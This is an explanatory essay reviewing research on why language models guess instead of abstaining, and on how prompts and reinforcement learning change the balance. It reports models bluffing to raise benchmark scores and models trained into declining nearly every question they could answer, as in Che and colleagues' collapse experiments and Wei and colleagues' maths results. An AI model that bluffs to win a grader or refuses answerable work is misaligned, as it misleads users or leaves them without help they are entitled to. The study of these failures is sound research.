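When errors carry no penalty, Chow's rule puts the confidence threshold for answering at zero. A guess then never scores lower than an abstention, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right.

The paper proves a slightly more general version. It calls a grader binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. The test-taker doesn't know which responses earn a 1, but has some beliefs about it. At least one response must earn a 1, so at least one has a positive chance under those beliefs, and giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining. The argument still holds if the model can search the web, because some searches find nothing useful, and guessing then still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

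Two models might each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One declines the other 40. The other guesses and gets four of them right, so it scores 64 and ranks higher, although it has also given 36 wrong answers. Deducting L points for each wrong answer would reverse the order once L exceeds 1/9, because the 40 guesses earn 4 − 36L in total.

This incentive would do little harm if models had few gaps in their knowledge, but the paper argues that gaps are unavoidable after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen often enough. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The result applies to models whose probabilities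 match the text they learned from. A finished assistant could still avoid hallucination. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Developers could teach a model to decline in the later stages of training, which is where the scoring matters.

The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks to see how common binary grading is. These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (fixing faults in real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts). Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. Even there, the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a passable reply containing false statements. Four of the ten use language models as graders,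 and these sometimes accept wrong answers as right, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

The survey is good evidence of what the tests reward but weaker evidence of why models guess, because developers don't have to train a model on the score a leaderboard reports. OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the newer model guessed clearly less often. The last three columns, calculated from the published rates, give the points each model would earn per 100 questions.

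| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors. Such scoring rewards guessing, but OpenAI built GPT-5-thinking-mini anyway, which declines half the questions and loses two points of accuracy as a result. It still answered too often for most purposes. It was right on only 46 percent of the questions it attempted, so at L = 1 it would have scored higher by declining every question.

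### Stating the penalty in the question

An open rubric is a test question that tells the model how the grader will score errors and abstentions. OpenAI's paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Setting t = 0 produces ordinary binary grading, and the instructions can then ask for a best guess.

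Some human exams, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers, with the penalty stated in the instructions to candidates.

Earlier hallucination tests had included penalties for errors, but mostly without telling the model. When the penalty is hidden, the test favours a bold model if its designer happened to set a low penalty and a cautious model if the penalty is high. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best at every setting, by answering less often as the penalty rises. Developers are also more likely to accept the result as fair, even if the thresholds are arbitrary. The paper recommends adding these instructions to the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, because those benchmarks would still reward guessing if researchers only added another specialised hallucination test.

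A model has what the paper calls behavioural calibration if, at every threshold t, it answers when its chance of being right is above t and declines otherwise. Testers can check this without asking the model for a percentage. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions at t = 0.75, and 50 of those 70 at t = 0.9. Of the 20 answers it gave only at the lower threshold, 75 to 90 percent should be right, which is 15 to 18 answers. If only ten are right, the model was answering too freely at 0.75.

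Open rubrics are limited because users seldom state a penalty. A model could do well at every threshold and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. The paper says that penalties based on real harm might be ideal but are impractical, because they depend on the problem, the application and the users. Lei and colleagues have since attempted such penalties in UtilityBench. A rubric with three outcomes also has no category for an informative hedge and treats every error as equally bad.

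### Ten models and penalties of up to 100

Wang and colleagues tested whether models respond to stated penalties, using a procedure they call RiskEval. They gave ten models questions from GSM8K (school maths problems), the hardest part of GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and it asked for a numerical confidence. They varied only L, from 0 to 100, and never told the models what confidence threshold the penalty implied.

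When L rose, the models' average confidence stayed about the same, as it should. They did better on this than the small models in Yamin and colleagues' experiments, but the share of questions they declined hardly changed either. At L = 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure, yet these models still answered almost every question.

The researchers then decided for the models whether to answer, releasing an answer only if the model's stated confidence was at least L / (1 + L). The table compares this rule with the models' own decisions on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + L. On this scale, getting everything wrong scores close to −1, declining everything scores 0, and a perfect model scores at most 0.09.

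| Model | Average stated confidence | Model decides | Threshold rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
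| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemma 3n | 88% | −0.862 | −0.295 |

The rule recovered more than four fifths of GPT-5-mini's loss and nearly all of GPT-5-nano's. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it.

I think these results support the second half of that claim better than the first. All ten models still score below zero under the rule, so a program that declined every question would beat them all. GPT-5-nano comes closest to zero mainly because its stated confidence is low and seldom reaches the 91 percent that L = 10 requires. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points on average, so it was hardly useful. GPQA provides better evidence. At the same penalties, the rule raised GPT-5-mini from −0.181 to 0.007 and Gemini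 3 Flash from −0.063 to 0.007. These scores are slightly better than declining everything, so the models' confidence must have helped pick out right answers.

Wang and colleagues also report that the models' decisions mostly agreed with the rule up to a penalty of about 5, then abruptly stopped agreeing from 10 upwards, which they describe as a transition into unstable behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the models kept answering whatever the penalty. A model that always answers will agree with the rule until the rule's confidence threshold for answering passes the model's own confidence. That threshold is 83 percent at a penalty of 5 and 91 percent at 10, and five of the ten models had an average confidence between those figures.

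The prompt may have contributed to the lack of abstention. After listing the scores, it told the model to provide its best answer and a confidence level, and a model that took this literally would never abstain. A second version added that the model should abstain if it was not confident enough. This changed almost nothing, but the prompt still asked for a best answer, so its instructions conflicted.

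### Separating the answer from the bet

Models can recognise a bad bet when they don't also have a question to answer. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions with four options and told them how many points each outcome was worth. In one test, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice. On GPQA, the models refused only 6 to 42 percent of the questions. When the researchers replaced the question with a pure gamble that had the same payoffs and four options, worded 100 different ways, the models refused 93 to 99 percent of the time.

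Wu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is combining three tasks: answering the question, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs. They compared four ways of prompting. The first left out the payoffs, the second stated them, the third also listed the three tasks as steps in a single prompt, and the fourth gave each task its own prompt and passed each result to the next. The table shows the six models' average scores at L = 8, where answering everything correctly would score 1 and declining everything would score 0.

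| Questions | Payoffs not stated | Payoffs stated | Steps in one prompt | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | −0.619 | −0.573 | −0.600 | −0.162 |
| MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | −0.412 | −0.361 | −0.389 | 0.012 |
| GPQA | −3.661 | −3.471 | −3.434 | −1.312 |

Stating the payoffs helped slightly. Listing the steps in one prompt brought no consistent further gain, much as the extra instruction in RiskEval added nothing. Giving the steps in separate prompts helped a great deal, but it raised the average above what declining everything would earn only on MMLU. Two reasoning models tested on GPQA also improved greatly but stayed below that level. Compared with stating the payoffs in one prompt, separate prompts raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23.

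The written replies suggest why. With separate prompts, the models were far more likely to calculate the expected score of answering. In one example, a model that was 95 percent confident calculated that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55 points and rightly chose to answer. In another, a model with the same confidence and the same penalty did no calculation and concluded that the potential loss outweighed the gain, so skipping the arithmetic can also make a model too cautious.

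A model's decision to answer or decline can only be as good as the confidence estimate it relies on. For example, GPT-4o with separate prompts scored −0.054 on GPQA at L = 8 but −1.115 at L = 4, where the penalty for errors was half as large. The confidence thresholds for answering at these penalties are 89 and 80 percent. The lower score at L = 4 could be explained if GPT-4o reported confidences between the two thresholds for many questions it got wrong, because it would have declined them at the higher penalty and answered them at the lower one. Wu and colleagues also found that the models' confidence was better calibrated when they saw only the letter of their chosen answer, without the reasoning behind it. This improved the final score in 10 of 12 comparisons.

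Separate prompts did some harm when the penalty for errors was small. If a right answer earns eight points and a wrong one loses one, even a random guess among four options gains points on average, so a model should never refuse. The models sometimes refused anyway, and their average score on GPQA was 0.364 with separate prompts, down from 0.410 when the prompt did not mention the scoring. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases.

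### Paying the model to abstain

Both RiskEval and Wu and colleagues gave abstentions a score of zero, whereas *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded them. In its main prompt, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 0.7, so the threshold for answering is 70 percent. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

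Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked again and required a best guess. These forced answers show how many abstentions prevented an error and how many withheld a correct answer. The results below are for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which Moon also used.

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
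| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |
| Answers with the highest stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |

When allowed to say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini withheld more than half the answers it would have got right. I-CALM avoided most of this loss. But ranking the answers by stated confidence and releasing the same number of the highest-ranked ones did slightly better than letting the model decide which to withhold. This fits the results from RiskEval and from Wu and colleagues, where decisions about whether to answer also improved when they were separated from the step that produced the answer.

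Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstention by 28.7 percent over ranking by confidence when both answered the same share of questions. They measure quality as the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. The 28.7 percent averages three very different results: a fall of 8 percent for GPT-5 mini, a rise of 16 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a rise of 78 percent for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The prompt seems most useful for models whose stated confidence is poor. Adding its parts one at a time gave more consistent gains, and abstention quality was highest with the full prompt in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set.

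In the most informative test, Zong and colleagues left out the five principles and multiplied one payoff at a time by 100. The thresholds in the table follow from Chow's rule.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Errors withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

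Raising the penalty for errors from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini decline nearly everything, but it made no real difference. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, though still far smaller than it should have been. When the model earned 40 points for abstaining and only one for a right answer, it should never have answered, yet it answered more than two thirds of the questions it could get right. When a right answer was worth 100 points, it should have answered practically everything, but it still declined 40 percent of the questions it would have got wrong.

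The size of the penalty had little effect, but GPT-5 mini did abstain more when a wrong answer lost one point than when it lost nothing. Adding the five principles to the main prompt lowered coverage from 68 to 56 percent, although the principles changed no payoff. A model calculating expected scores would have ignored the principles and responded strongly to a penalty of 100. GPT-5 mini did the reverse, so it was probably responding to the general tone of the instructions.

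### Why the studies seem to disagree

RiskEval found that models ignore penalties, while *I-CALM* describes payoffs as an effective way to control abstention. Both studies tested GPT-5 mini, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflict. Differences in what each study varied explain most of it. RiskEval changed only the size of the penalty, which made no difference in *I-CALM* either. The larger effects in *I-CALM* came from the reward for abstaining and from the principles, neither of which RiskEval used.

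The type of question probably matters too. PopQA asks for simple facts about subjects that are often obscure, and a model may have a fairly clear signal that it has no information about a minor film director. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model can nearly always construct an argument that leads to some answer, and the very high confidences in RiskEval suggest that it then accepts the argument uncritically. Wu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which always offer a plausible option. RiskEval's request for a best answer may have further reduced abstention.

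Lei and colleagues' results with newer models support the same conclusion, since a short hint about confidence usually helped more than an instruction to weigh the consequences of an error.

A cleaner test would keep the threshold fixed and change only how the prompt expresses it. For example, payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining imply the same threshold as +0.6, −1.4 and 0, because subtracting 0.4 from every payoff doesn't change the differences between them. A model that follows Chow's rule would treat the two sets identically. If a model abstained much more under the first set, it would be responding to the word "reward" and not to the stakes.

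A deployer who knows how much harm an error would do has little reason to let the model calculate whether to answer. The deployer can ask the model for a confidence score separately, recalibrate it and apply the threshold in ordinary software. Developers can also train models on the penalties they will later state.

### What newer models do at a fixed penalty

None of these three studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The AA-Omniscience benchmark covers many of them, but with only one penalty for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining neither adds nor subtracts points. That makes L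 = 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. The other 36 would have done at least as well by declining every question. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new edition dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so models have probably improved more since 2025 than these scores show.

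Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong. It is

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. The lowest rates are 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 percent for Command A+.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model gets better. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20 percent. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50 percent, though it has made no new errors. A model that declined everything would have a rate of zero.

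The published figures are enough to work out how two of the leading models reach their scores. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. The figures for its wrong answers and hallucination rate, and for Gemini 4 Carbon's right and wrong answers, are approximations calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
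|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 2 |

Fable gives about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if L is below roughly 0.5. At L = 3, it scores barely higher than a model that declines every question.

Models that know more have not reliably guessed less. GPT-5.5 at one point had the highest accuracy on the benchmark's earlier questions, 57 percent according to Artificial Analysis. But *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that it scored only 20 points, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. Those figures imply that it answered 37 percent of all questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 86 percent. Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on those questions, 17 percent.

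A model that declines often to keep its hallucination rate low can also give fewer right answers. Gemini 4 Argon is not among the top three by score, so with a hallucination rate of 4 percent it can have answered at most about 48 percent of the questions correctly. We can't tell whether it knew more of the answers without forcing it to answer, as *I-CALM* does. Because AA-Omniscience scores every model at L = 1, its results don't show whether Fable would hold back more if it lost nine points for an error, or whether Carbon would guess more freely in a quiz.

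## Training a model to choose between answering and abstaining

Stating a penalty in the prompt changes most models' behaviour very little, so some researchers have built the penalty into training instead. A model trained this way chooses when to decline, so nobody has to compare a confidence score with a threshold afterwards.

### Labelling questions "I don't know"

Earlier methods used supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to reproduce good answers to example questions. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that this teaches the model to guess, because the examples always contain an answer, even on subjects the model never learned about.

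The model first answers every training question once, and the researchers check its answers against the reference answers. They then add "I am sure" to the reference answer where the model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong, and fine-tune the model on the edited answers. A common variant instead replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" where the model was wrong. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses that variant and notes that the method is widely used.

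Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They measured average precision, which rises when a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On one set of exam questions, the largest model scored 69 with their method and 52 with ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the other differences were much smaller, and on one set of unfamiliar topics their method lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 78 to 75.

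Labels based on one attempt per question are noisy. If a model gets a question right 60 percent of the time, the label will be "sure" on six attempts out of ten. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter version as a baseline. They sampled 256 answers to each question and assigned "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. This removes most of the noise, but the model still learns to answer a question it gets right once in 256 attempts, which makes sense only if a wrong answer does almost no harm.

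The labels also become outdated, because they record which questions the model could answer before training, and training changes that. If the model gets better at finding facts in web pages, it may become able to answer a question labelled "I don't know", and training on that label then teaches it to withhold a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2026 comparison of confidence signals that such labels are specific to the version of the model that produced them.

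Models can also learn to decline too broadly. Wei and colleagues trained a model on "I don't know" labels for factual questions, then gave it school maths problems. It declined 91 percent of them and got 2 percent right. Before the training, it had solved 83 percent.

### Rewarding three outcomes

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by scoring the model's current replies. TruthRL gives a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This is the L = 1 scoring rule, under which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

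In each training step, the model writes several replies to a question, and a second language model marks them against the reference answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. A separate KL penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

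The table works out the advantages for three possible groups of four replies.

| Replies in the group | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "I don't know", 3 wrong | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 1 "I don't know", 2 wrong | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 right, 1 "I don't know", 1 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

Training makes "I don't know" more likely when wrong replies outnumber right ones in a group, and less likely when the reverse is true. This is Chow's rule with a threshold of one half, applied to the model's current ability. If abstentions scored −1 like errors, every reply in a group with no right replies would have an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from that group.

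Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other collections, with and without retrieved documents. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with up to 50 web pages per question. The share of questions declined is calculated from the other figures.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
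| None, prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Imitating reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions scored as errors | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Training that scored abstentions as errors produced the most right answers, about 4 more per hundred questions than TruthRL, but also about 20 more wrong ones. That scoring would be better only if L were below about 0.2. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL declined 84.5 percent and got the rest wrong, while the models that never declined were nearly always wrong.

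The improvement carried over to other questions. Without retrieved documents, Llama's average error rate across the four collections fell from 53 to 21 percent, while its share of correct answers fell only from 32 to 31 percent. TruthRL also did not reduce accuracy on the school maths problems, which was 85 percent after training.

Wei and colleagues also tested a reward that used labels assigned before training. On questions labeled unknown, the model received +1 for "I don't know" and −1 for anything else, even a correct answer. Llama's score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attribute to the labels becoming outdated as the model learned.

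Refreshing the labels during training helps up to a point. Wei and colleagues tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, and made "I don't know" the better reply to questions the model couldn't answer. With one fixed set of pairs, Llama averaged −10.1 across the four collections. When they rebuilt the pairs after each round of training, the average rose to 12.6 by the third round, still below TruthRL's 25.6, and then fell to −2.0 in the fourth.

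### Changing the reward for abstaining

A developer who wants a more cautious model could raise the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above (1 + r) / 2. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three values of r. The share of right answers and the scores at L = 3 are calculated from their results.

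| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The paper concludes that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance and that +0.5 encourages too much abstention. But it judges all three models by their score at L = 1, which is the score that a reward of 0 trains for. A reward of +0.5 corresponds to a penalty of L = 3, and the model trained with that reward scores best there.

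The reward has only a weak effect on how often a model answers, though. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment without retrieved documents, using three models and three sets of factual questions, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards in eight of the nine pairings of model and question set. Qwen2.5 7B answered 74, 73 and 73 percent of TriviaQA questions as the threshold implied by the reward rose from 25 to 75 percent. On PopQA, it answered slightly more questions at the highest threshold than at the lowest.

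They also tried abstention rewards close to −1. At exactly −1, where an abstention scores the same as an error, Qwen answered nearly everything. At −0.9, which implies a threshold of only 5 percent, coverage dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further made little difference.

Dividing by the standard deviation may explain the jump. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages are the same whether an abstention scores 0.1 more than an error or a full point more. On questions the model always gets wrong, a small difference in score therefore pushes it towards abstaining as hard as a large one does.

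### How training can silence a model

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure, in which a model trained with a correct scoring rule stops answering almost entirely.

Suppose L = 4.5, which makes the threshold 82 percent. A model has a 25 percent chance of getting each of 80 hard questions right and a 95 percent chance for each of 20 easy ones. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725.

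| Policy | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.145 |

Answering only the easy questions is best, but declining every question achieves 94 percent of the possible improvement over answering every question. A model can achieve this by becoming less willing to answer, without learning to tell easy questions from hard ones.

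Once the model has nearly stopped answering, training has little power to start it again. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question and p the probability that its answer would be right. The reward pushes its willingness to answer up or down with a strength of

a(1 − a) × [p − (1 − p)L]

The bracket is the expected score from answering, which is positive for easy questions. But the factor in front shrinks from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. Almost every sampled reply is then an abstention that scores 0, so training has almost no answers to reward.

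The KL penalty should pull the model back towards its original behaviour, but its pull contains the same factor:

a(1 − a) × β × (distance from the original model)

Here β is the weight the developers give the penalty, and the distance is the change in the log-odds of answering. The penalty averages over the replies the model now gives, so moving from one answer in 10,000 attempts to one in 5,000 hardly changes it, even though that is an improvement.

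The total penalty for always abstaining is also small. For a model that originally answered 88 percent of the time, it is β × ln(1 / 0.12), or about 2.1β. Che and colleagues take β to be between 0.001 and 0.05 in typical training, so the penalty is at most about 0.11 points per question, compared with the roughly two points that abstaining gains in the example.

Average reward therefore rises towards zero while coverage vanishes. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. This looks like steady learning on a chart of average reward, so a developer would need to plot coverage as well to see the problem.

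Their proof requires three conditions, and in the class of models they analyse, removing any one of them prevents the collapse.

- Answering everything must lose points on average, which happens when the model's overall accuracy is below the threshold. Even a strong model can meet this condition if the penalty is high. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, could have got at most 78 percent of AA-Omniscience questions right, which is below the 90 percent threshold for L = 9.
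- The questions must share a bounded readout. This means that the model decides whether to answer each question from a common confidence signal with a limited range, added to a general willingness to answer. Errors on hard questions lower that general willingness, and on easy questions the signal can't rise far enough to make up for it. A model with a separate setting for each question would not collapse.
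- Abstaining must be a discrete action that the model can choose during training, so that choosing it removes the answer that training would have scored.

After the collapse, the model keeps learning, very slowly, to tell questions worth answering from those that aren't, and it may eventually start answering again. But the time this takes grows exponentially with how much better it has to get at telling them apart.

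Some common remedies don't help. A bonus for varied behaviour fades along with the rest of the training signal. Some training systems discard groups in which every reply earned the same reward and sample new ones, but this leaves the expected reward signal per sampled reply unchanged. A KL penalty averaged over the original model's replies would keep its strength, because it would heavily penalize never giving answers that the original often gave, but standard training averages over the replies of the model being trained.

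### How rare answers erase the penalty

GRPO adds a separate problem once answers become rare. Suppose one reply in a group of eight is an answer and seven are abstentions. If the answer is right, its reward is 1, the group's average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so its advantage is 0.875 / 0.331, or about 2.65. If it is wrong at L = 4.5, the average is −0.5625 and the standard deviation is 1.488, so its advantage is −3.9375 / 1.488, or about −2.65, the same size as for a right answer.

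The two advantages are equal in size for any value of L, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation in proportion. Right and wrong answers therefore carry equal weight, as if L were 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 82 percent to 50 percent. At L = 4.5, the model should abstain on a question it gets right 70 percent of the time, since each answer loses 0.65 points on average. But if the model rarely answers that question, GRPO trains it to answer more often.

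When answers are common, GRPO pushes in the correct direction on the same question. The two effects balance where the model answers about once per group of replies. So on questions with accuracy between 50 and 82 percent, the group size determines how often the model answers, and the developers' penalty has little influence.

Che and colleagues tested this by training a small gate with four adjustable numbers on top of a frozen language model. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same training signal. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 shifted the answer rate at which the behaviour changed by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

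### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues then trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on trivia questions. Questions that the model got right 15 to 35 percent of the time made up 80 percent of the training mixture, and questions that it got right at least 90 percent of the time made up the rest. The model's first token had to be either a symbol for answering or one for refusing, so the researchers could read off the exact probability that it would answer. Their training method does not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion could not have caused any collapse.

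On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model could still answer correctly when the researchers forced it to answer. Across 256 sampled replies per question, it was right 94 to 97 percent of the time throughout training.

Repeating each run with the same random choices, but ignoring the rewards from the hard questions, kept the median probability of answering the easy questions at 1.000. The rewards from the hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward signal was 0 and the pull towards the original model was less than a billionth. In the comparison run, the reward signal was 108.

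A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version behaved differently later in training. This model started out more cautious, answering only 51 percent of the questions it could answer when it had the option to decline. Its median probability of answering the easy questions also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, with no sign by step 5,000 that it would recover. The median then rose to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean reached only 0.65, so many easy questions still went unanswered.

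These experiments are strong evidence that a model can abstain on questions it can answer. The forced answers rule out lost knowledge, and the comparison runs identify the cause. The experiments are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because both models come from one family, the questions have short answers, and the researchers built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points. The researchers also did not test refusals in free text. The proof does not cover ordinary language models, in which answers and refusals share parameters, so the experiments extend the result beyond what was proved.

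A separate project, *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar collapse under less artificial conditions. It gave models 1 point for success, 0 for an error and a reward c in between for a safe fallback, so c is the chance of success above which an attempt earns more on average than the fallback. With c = 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B learned to abstain on every maths problem in its training set, although it could reason freely before writing "I don't know". A 4-billion-parameter model playing Minesweeper with c = 0.5 learned never to finish a game.

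They studied the cause by training a small neural network on a maze game, where it could head for the goal or retreat to a safe square. At c = 0.1 it stopped retreating, and at every value they tried from 0.3 upwards, it always retreated. Standard training worked only when c was below the network's current success rate. That matches Che and colleagues' first condition, because attempting every maze then earns more on average than always retreating.

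Arora and colleagues avoid the collapse by changing what training maximises:

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm makes each success count for more as successes become rarer, which offsets the fading signal. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained this way, with instructions asking for different degrees of caution. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths competition, switching from the boldest instruction to the most cautious cut the model's error rate from 79 to 9 percent and its success rate by only 3 percentage points. So a model can learn abstaining as an action without always choosing it, if the training objective gives enough weight to rare successes.

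### Why TruthRL kept answering

Che and colleagues see no contradiction between their result and TruthRL's success. TruthRL sets the penalty L to 1, so GRPO's distortion, which turns every penalty into 1, changes nothing. They also suggest that TruthRL's training questions probably did not meet the first condition, because retrieved documents make right answers more common. The CRAG results fit this suggestion, since the Llama model trained to imitate reference answers never declined and got 50.7 percent right. With a penalty of 1, the points for its right answers would roughly cancel the penalties for its wrong ones.

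In one experiment, TruthRL trained a model to decline almost every question. Wei and colleagues had replaced the language model that marked the answers with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model got 3.6 percent of questions wrong and scored −3.6, which means that it got essentially none right and declined the other 96 percent. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the checker's cruder signal. If the checker rejected right answers because of their wording, those answers would have lost points too, and the first condition would have held.

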